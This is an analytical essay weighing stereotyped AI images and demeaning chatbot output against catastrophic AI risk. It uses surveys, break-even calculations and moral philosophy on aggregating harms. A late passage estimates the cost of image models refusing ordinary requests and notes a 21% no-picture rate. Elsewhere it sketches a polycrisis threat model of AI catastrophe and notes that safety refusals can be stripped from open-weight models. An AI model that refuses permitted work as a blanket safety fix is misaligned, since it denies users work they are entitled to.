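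A year later, the federal government's concern was almost the opposite. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI". In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework for managing AI risks.

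The order is also concerned with how models portray people. Its leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers. It differs from NIST on which portrayals are wrong and what causes them. GPT Image 2's all-male pictures of lone programmers would also fail a strict test of accuracy.

The order also cites a model that said a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even if that were necessary to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Nearly everyone would reject that answer, including most people who think misgendering is a serious wrong. But the choice is easy because the catastrophe in the example would otherwise be certain. Officials who divide a budget between bias and biological weapons have to weigh a widespread harm that is already happening against a much worse one that may never happen.

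### What the international report leaves out

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had a section on bias. The second, published in February 2026, has no such section, and its risk chapters cover criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy.

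The experts narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, a choice much like that of the European drafters. Bias is an older problem, and it occurs in weak models as well as strong ones. The change doesn't mean that the experts compared bias with these risks and found it smaller, but a minister who reads only the 2026 edition could easily think that bias had become less important.

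### Where developers put bias

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies have concentrated on much the same dangers, and Google DeepMind's has also included harmful manipulation. None of the three frameworks has a category for stereotyping.

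OpenAI says it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (the model adds something that was not possible before) and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stereotyped portrayals are plausible and at least partly measurable. But they are not net new, because television and advertising already spread them, and nobody has shown that they do damage on the required scale. They are also gradual, and a developer can correct them after release.

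These criteria make sense for deciding when to hold back a model, since after a biological attack it may be too late to correct the mistake. They are less suited to ranking harms in general, because a harm that builds up slowly can stay off the list however large it becomes.

Companies deal with bias outside their catastrophic-risk frameworks, mainly in their rules for how models should behave and in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results in system cards from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes to interpret ambiguous scenes. For example, a model might be given a scene with an old and a young person and asked which of them is forgetful. The two companies' frameworks set no BBQ score for withholding a model, but evidence that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon triggers extra safeguards.

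A company may still act on a problem that the framework leaves out. No framework required Google to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people, but Google did so when users objected. Public anger is an unreliable way to set priorities, though, because a steady skew in a model's output rarely provokes it.

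## Comparison with catastrophic risks

Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on rare disasters. The usual justification is that the expected size of a harm is its probability times its severity, so a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a small loss that is certain. Using this argument to rank disasters above skewed images requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is, and people who study AI disagree enormously about that probability.

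### How likely a catastrophe is

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much the same writing, so their estimates are far from independent.

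Some people who have worked at the leading companies give much higher figures. Several appear in the notes to Klainerman's (2026) essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would make little sense because they cover different periods and depend on different conditions.

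The answers also depend on who responds and on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, in surveys about when machines will be able to do human work, the median date differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about the automation of labour or about machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI and extinction gave a mean probability of 50.5% before it began, about three times the researchers' mean. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

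Comparing a catastrophe with the earlier estimate for skewed pictures means converting deaths into wellbeing-years, which takes an assumption. Suppose that each death costs someone 40 years of life at a satisfaction of 7 out of 10, and that life at 2 out of 10 is no better than being dead. One death then costs 40 × 5 = 200 wellbeing-years. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is

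0.10 × 8,000,000,000 × 200 = 160 billion wellbeing-years

That is about 600 million times the middle estimate of 270 for a year of skewed pictures of people at work, and more than a thousand times the highest estimate of 125 million. The calculation treats a permanent loss of human power as if it killed everyone, which overstates the loss, but it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If the probability were 0.1% instead of 10%, the expected loss would still be 13 times the highest estimate for the pictures.

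This is a strong case for taking catastrophe seriously, but companies and governments choose between projects that each make a small difference, not between removing all the skew and removing all the risk. They need to know how small a reduction in the risk would be worth as much as correcting the skew in the pictures.

### A break-even sum

Take a disaster that kills a million people, the threshold in the experts' survey, and let c be the cut in its probability that would match a harm of H wellbeing-years:

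c = H / (1,000,000 × 200)

For the middle estimate, c = 270 / 200,000,000, or about one in 740,000. Lowering a 10% chance of the disaster to 9.999865% would prevent as much expected harm as removing a year's skew from pictures of people at work.

| Harm removed | Wellbeing-years | Matching cut in the chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, bottom of the likely range | 5 | 1 in 40 million |
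| Pictures, middle estimate | 270 | 1 in 740,000 |
| Pictures, top of the likely range | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Pictures, every input high | 125 million | 5 in 8 |
| Demeaning posts, middle estimate | 9 | 1 in 22 million |
| Demeaning posts, every input high | 900,000 | 1 in 220 |

Across the likely range of harm from the pictures, the reduction in catastrophic risk that would do as much good as fixing them varies by a factor of 20,000. At the low end, almost any useful work on catastrophic risk would be worth more than fixing the pictures. At the high end, a project would have to lower the chance of a million deaths by 0.05 percentage points to do as much good, which is a lot to expect of one team. If every input is set high, even eliminating a 10% risk wouldn't be enough.

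Some assumptions in this calculation give the catastrophe more weight. Repairing a model may help for longer than the one year counted, and ten years without the skew would raise the middle break-even point to one in 74,000. The calculation also covers only pictures of people at work, which are a small part of what models produce. If all stereotyped, demeaning and missing portrayals together did a thousand times as much harm as those pictures, the break-even point for a one-year repair would be one in 740. The experts' severity table also treats a million deaths as equivalent to a loss of $100 billion, which is worth only about 6 million wellbeing-years at the value HM Treasury uses. Taking that equivalence literally would mean raising every figure in the last column about 35-fold.

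A larger problem is that nobody can measure a change of one in 740,000 in the chance of something that has never happened. People who work on catastrophic risk can argue that their projects reduce the risk by more than that, and many of the projects probably do, but they can't check. Some projects may raise the risk, for example by publishing a test that shows others what a dangerous model can do. The break-even figure is most useful for asking people who propose such projects whether they have a believable account of how their work would make at least this much difference.

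### Whether small harms can add up to a death

At 200 wellbeing-years per death, the middle estimate implies that a year of skewed pictures is about as bad as 1.35 deaths, and that 740,000 such years would be as bad as a million deaths. Some readers will find the first equivalence absurd, because glancing at a picture of a male programmer is nothing like being killed. But the philosopher Alastair Norcross has argued that they should accept equivalences of this kind.

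*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) asks whether it could be right to kill one innocent person to spare a vast number of people an hour-long mild headache. Most people say no, however large the number. Norcross replies with a chain of comparisons. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations. That number of mutilations is less bad than a larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. Someone who accepts every comparison, and also accepts that "better than" is transitive, has to conclude that one death is better than some enormous number of headaches.

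Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the links, which means believing that a single case of some injury is worse than any number of cases of a slightly milder one. Norcross thinks this is implausible at every link, even the one between death and severe mutilation, because rejecting that link would mean that one person dying is worse than everyone in the universe being severely mutilated.

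Norcross's other argument is that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of many small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. He considers several ways to distinguish this case from the headaches. One is that drivers choose to take the risk, though children and people who die from exhaust fumes don't.

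A similar chain could run from death to being driven from home by a mob, then to losing a career to harassment, hearing a slur, and finally seeing a skewed picture. If enough cases of each harm are worse than one case of the harm before it, then some number of skewed pictures is worse than a death. Norcross's argument doesn't establish that number, though, and anyone who finds 1.35 deaths too high can lower the estimate of harm and still accept that small harms add up.

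*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) uses risks to argue that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would be expected to die. And running that risk is better than having the headache, as people show when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. We can use the same method to check the middle estimate for the pictures. Spread across four billion women and girls, it is an average loss equal to a one-in-three-billion risk of death each, which is probably far less than the risk of crossing a road. That seems about right for a harm that most of them would never notice.

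### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon devised the best-known thought experiment against adding up small harms. An accident at a television station has mashed a worker's hand, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Freeing the worker, Jones, would mean switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. Scanlon thought that the station should rescue him at once, however many people were watching. Not everyone shares this intuition, and Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that the example would succeed as an appeal to commonly held convictions.

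Scanlon's contractualism explains why numbers shouldn't matter here. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that each person may object only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. A million viewers have no stronger objection than one, because none of them loses more than 15 minutes. On this view, a billion skewed pictures could never outweigh a death unless they did something terrible to at least one person.

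The same rule has trouble with easier cases. Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six has the same objection to drowning, so if objections can't be added, the lifeguard has no reason to save the five rather than the one.

*Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025) calls Scanlon's earlier ban on adding up different people's reasons a mistake. He now thinks that numbers can count, but that only relevant reasons add up, and that relevance depends on people's relationships as well as on how much they stand to lose. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken their money, so the number of viewers matters when it schedules routine maintenance. But its obligation to them lapses while a man is in agony, so they then have no relevant reasons to add up.

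This version is sensible guidance for a developer. If its engineers must choose between retraining an image model and fixing a fault that is about to kill someone, complaints about the images don't count. The complaints and the number of people who have them do matter if the alternative to retraining is adding a new art style. The developer also owes more than a stranger would to the people its product stereotypes.

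However, Scanlon says he has no general account of when a consideration is relevant and knows of no satisfactory account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. The stakes in most real choices fall somewhere between a man's life and an art style, so people applying the theory must rely on judgment.

### Which claims may count

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed a rule for the middle ground in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) and developed it in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015). A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should then satisfy the set of claims that count with the greatest total strength.

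Voorhoeve decides whether a claim counts by imagining being the person who has it and caring about oneself as much as morality permits. Someone about to become paraplegic may use her own money to save her legs, even if the money could have saved a stranger's life, but someone about to get a headache may not use it to prevent the headache. By this test, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 64% agreed with both judgments. Another 31% thought that no number of either could outweigh a death, and only 4% agreed with Norcross that enough of either could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably overrepresented people interested in the problem.

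It would be wrong to choose a year without skewed pictures over saving a stranger's life, so under Voorhoeve's rule, no number of claims to such a year can outweigh one death, let alone a million. But the pictures may not affect everyone equally. The same 270 wellbeing-years might consist of billions of losses too small to notice, or of ten-year losses to each of 27 women who gave up careers that would have suited them. A woman might be allowed to keep such a career even if giving it up would save a stranger, and in that case her claim would count. H is the same in both cases, so applying the rule requires data on how the losses are distributed, which no study of AI has collected.

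The philosopher Joe Horton has argued that this rule, like all views of its kind, faces a "fatal dilemma", which Hart sets out and disputes in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Under some versions of the rule, combining two decisions can reverse the result, because the two groups that have the weaker case in each separate decision have the stronger case together. A regulator who considered two pairs of projects one at a time could then make the opposite choice from the one she would make if she considered them together.

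For AI, the most important gap in Voorhoeve's argument is that it covers only cases where the outcomes are certain, whereas work on catastrophe usually lowers a probability. Cutting the chance of a million deaths by one in 740,000 lowers each living person's risk of dying by only about one in six billion. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare what each person stands to gain in advance or what could eventually happen to people. On the first approach, both sides consist of minute benefits to billions of people, and it is fair to add them up. On the second, one side includes someone's death, so the harm from the pictures no longer counts. Road safety suggests the first approach, because officials who gave any chance of death absolute priority over inconvenience would have to ban private cars. This is a reason to keep the break-even sum for small changes in risk, even if one rejects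 it when a particular person is about to die.

### Equal standing as a right

Some people would reject all of these sums, because they think a person's standing as an equal shouldn't be traded for other benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives an example that supports them, comparing a rule that allocates burdens by race with one that allocates the same burdens at random. The total loss of wellbeing could be identical, but the people burdened under the racist rule have an extra complaint that H doesn't include: the rule treats their race as a reason to burden them.

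Scanlon adds that people need to be able to count on good treatment, as well as to receive it on each occasion. A promise would be worthless if anyone could break it whenever someone else stood to gain slightly more. Similarly, a minority wouldn't have equal standing if it could expect respect only as long as that produced the most benefit overall. But Scanlon thinks people may break a promise when that is the only way to help someone in serious need.

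An absolute rule is harder to defend, because the victims of a catastrophe have rights too. If no number of deaths could justify a demeaning output, a developer ought to let a million people die rather than generate one slur. Norcross makes the same objection to the idea that killing one person is worse than letting any number die, which implies that killing one person is worse than letting everyone die, including that person.

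A defender of rights can reply that violating a right is different from failing to stop someone else from violating one. On this view, a developer is responsible for its chatbot's insults, while the terrorist is responsible for the attack. This has some merit, but a company whose model explains how to make the weapon has also contributed to the deaths. The distinction is even less useful for dividing a safety budget, because preventing slurs and preventing attacks both protect people, and funding one over the other doesn't itself violate anyone's rights.

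Rights are more helpful as a limit on methods. They would forbid a company from deliberately demeaning a group to benefit everyone else. In practice this restricts little, because preventing a pandemic, for example, hardly ever requires demeaning anyone.

### Whether portrayals can lead to catastrophe

The comparison so far has treated the two kinds of harm as separate. If demeaning portrayals help cause disasters, part of the harm from those disasters should be counted as representational harm. The break-even figure implies that the total harm from a year of skewed pictures would double if they raised the chance of a million deaths by only one in 740,000. No study could detect or rule out so weak a link, so it matters whether anyone has a believable mechanism for it.

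The best evidence for such a mechanism is the research on Rwandan radio, but those broadcasts added to killing that armed groups had already organised. No such groups were involved with Grok's posts or with pictures of male programmers.

The more likely danger is that a government or militia would use a model to write its propaganda. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that language models can already produce disinformation cheaply, tailor it to particular groups and write about as persuasively as people do. The user would choose the message, so it would make no difference if the model's pictures showed a more balanced mix of programmers. A model that reliably refused to describe an ethnic group as vermin would help a little, but a determined government could remove the refusals from a model with downloadable weights.

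Bales also describes a slower route to disaster. In his "polycrisis" model, AI causes several different harms, the harms make one another worse, and the combined result is a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The model doesn't require a machine that tries to take over. He assumes that many people and institutions still hold power, and that change is slow enough for people to follow. In a related account, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes existential risk that builds up gradually, which she calls "accumulative" as opposed to "decisive".

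The second part of the model does most of the work. If H(A) and H(B) are the harms that two problems would do separately, Bales needs

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

by a wide margin. For example, mass unemployment might be manageable in a country where people trust the news, and disinformation might be manageable in a country where people have jobs, but the two together could bring down a government.

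Bales's examples include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. Stereotyping could also belong on the list if it weakens trust between groups, so that people blame a minority when jobs disappear. This is plausible, given the many historical cases of scapegoating, but it requires several steps, and researchers have shown only that model outputs produce small and mostly short-lived changes in belief. Bales claims only that the polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without expecting any one of them. His model is not evidence that a biased image generator is an existential threat.

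The link is therefore strong for organised propaganda during a conflict, weak for open abuse by a popular chatbot, and speculative for bland stereotypes.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Many critics of talk about human extinction from AI object more to the attention it takes up than to the calculations behind it. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and responds to it. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects similar reactions to that year's public warnings about AI. AI researcher Mark Riedl argued that funding and attention are limited, and AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from real issues. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural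 imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords also warned that fears of apocalypse shouldn't distract policymakers.

The complaint that one AI risk distracts from another assumes a fixed amount of attention, but Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that the amount could grow. A minister who hears about extinction might take an interest in AI for the first time and then also fund work on bias. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, found that people worried about bias complain about distraction much more often than people worried about extinction do.

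He cites two early attempts to test the claim. Grunewald (2023) found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, but AI products were also becoming popular then, which could explain the rise. Friedrich (2023) found in an experiment that people who first encountered concerns about AI safety gave more support to work on AI ethics.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In three online studies between February and June 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain each saw either no headlines or five headlines on one topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then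 rated how likely various outcomes were, how capable AI was of causing them and how much they would matter.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group considered these harms more likely than existential ones. In the second study, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third study, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

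This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias. It doesn't settle the whole dispute, although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could rate every harm highly, because a high rating for one didn't require a lower rating for another. But a legislature has limited time, and a funder can't give the same money to research on both bioweapons and stereotypes. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, not years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about petitions and AI policy, but the published results on distraction concern only the ratings.

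Europe's Code of Practice and the second International AI Safety Report both gave bias a smaller place, which is the closest thing to evidence that concern about catastrophic risks crowds out work on bias. But neither change shows that any official devoted fewer resources to bias as a result. Researchers could test that directly by tracking grants, enforcement staff and parliamentary time by subject before and after such changes.

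### What the next pound could do

Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing the methods of ordinary risk management. A chemical company prepares for both small spills and threats to its whole business without asking which one is the real risk. It considers how likely each risk is, how large it is and how much more the company could do about it. Then it tolerates the risk, treats it, passes it to someone else or stops the activity that causes it. Whatever anyone believes about extinction, a lecturer who notices that a generated picture shows another man can easily treat the problem by choosing a different picture.

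The comparison depends heavily on cost. At £13,000 per wellbeing-year, removing the skew from a year of work pictures is worth £3.5 million on the middle estimate, with a likely range from £65,000 to £1.3 billion. If a complete fix cost £1 million, it would be worth buying on that middle estimate, but the same money might do more elsewhere. If a £1 billion programme lowered the chance of a million deaths by one percentage point, each £1 million would save an expected 2,000 wellbeing-years, about seven times as many as the fix. If the programme achieved only a tenth as much, each £1 million would save 200, and the fix would be the better choice. Nobody can estimate the effect of such a programme to within a factor of ten, so it is unclear which would be the better use of the money.

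Skew in generated images is more tractable than catastrophic risk in one respect, because a developer can retrain a model, generate another thousand images and see within days whether the skew has shrunk. Someone who works on catastrophic risk may never find out whether the work helped. On the other hand, nobody can undo a mistake that kills a million people, and irreversibility counts heavily under the UN test of severity.

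Much of the money and skill can't move between representational harms and catastrophic risks. Engineers who tune an image generator mostly don't know how to screen DNA orders for dangerous viruses, and biologists who do would have little use for that skill in fixing skewed pictures of programmers. It is more useful for these people to compare the tasks within their own jobs. An engineer might otherwise spend the week adding a new image style, and preventing a year of skewed images could easily matter more than that. The conflict is sharper for people such as legislators, large funders and company executives, because they can direct resources to either problem.

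Some measures help with both representational harms and catastrophic risks. A monitoring system that detected a change in a chatbot's behavior within an hour would have prevented most of Grok's sixteen hours of abuse, and it could also catch a model that had begun to give advice on weapons. Records of what models produce would help outside auditors estimate the reach of stereotypes and investigate attacks.

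Every fix also has side effects, which can cancel much of the benefit when the harm is mild. The easiest way to avoid a stereotyped picture is to refuse the request. If each refusal annoys a user for one minute, lowering their life satisfaction by 0.4 points during that time, then refusing 1% of a billion requests would lose users about 8 wellbeing-years, compared with the 270 that a perfect fix would gain. Refusing 21%, the share of requests for which Nano Banana 2 returned no picture in one test, would lose them about 160, more than half of that gain. Refusals can also cause representational harm, for example by leaving Muslims out when a model refuses to draw a Muslim wedding because the picture might be wrong.

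Forcing variety into every picture risks false depictions, as Google found with Gemini's multiracial German soldiers. A better fix would vary the people only when neither the request nor the setting determines their identity. A request for a programmer would then produce a range of people, while a request for a medieval pope would not. This would take more work than a blanket rule, and developers would need to test for false depictions and refusals as carefully as for stereotypes.
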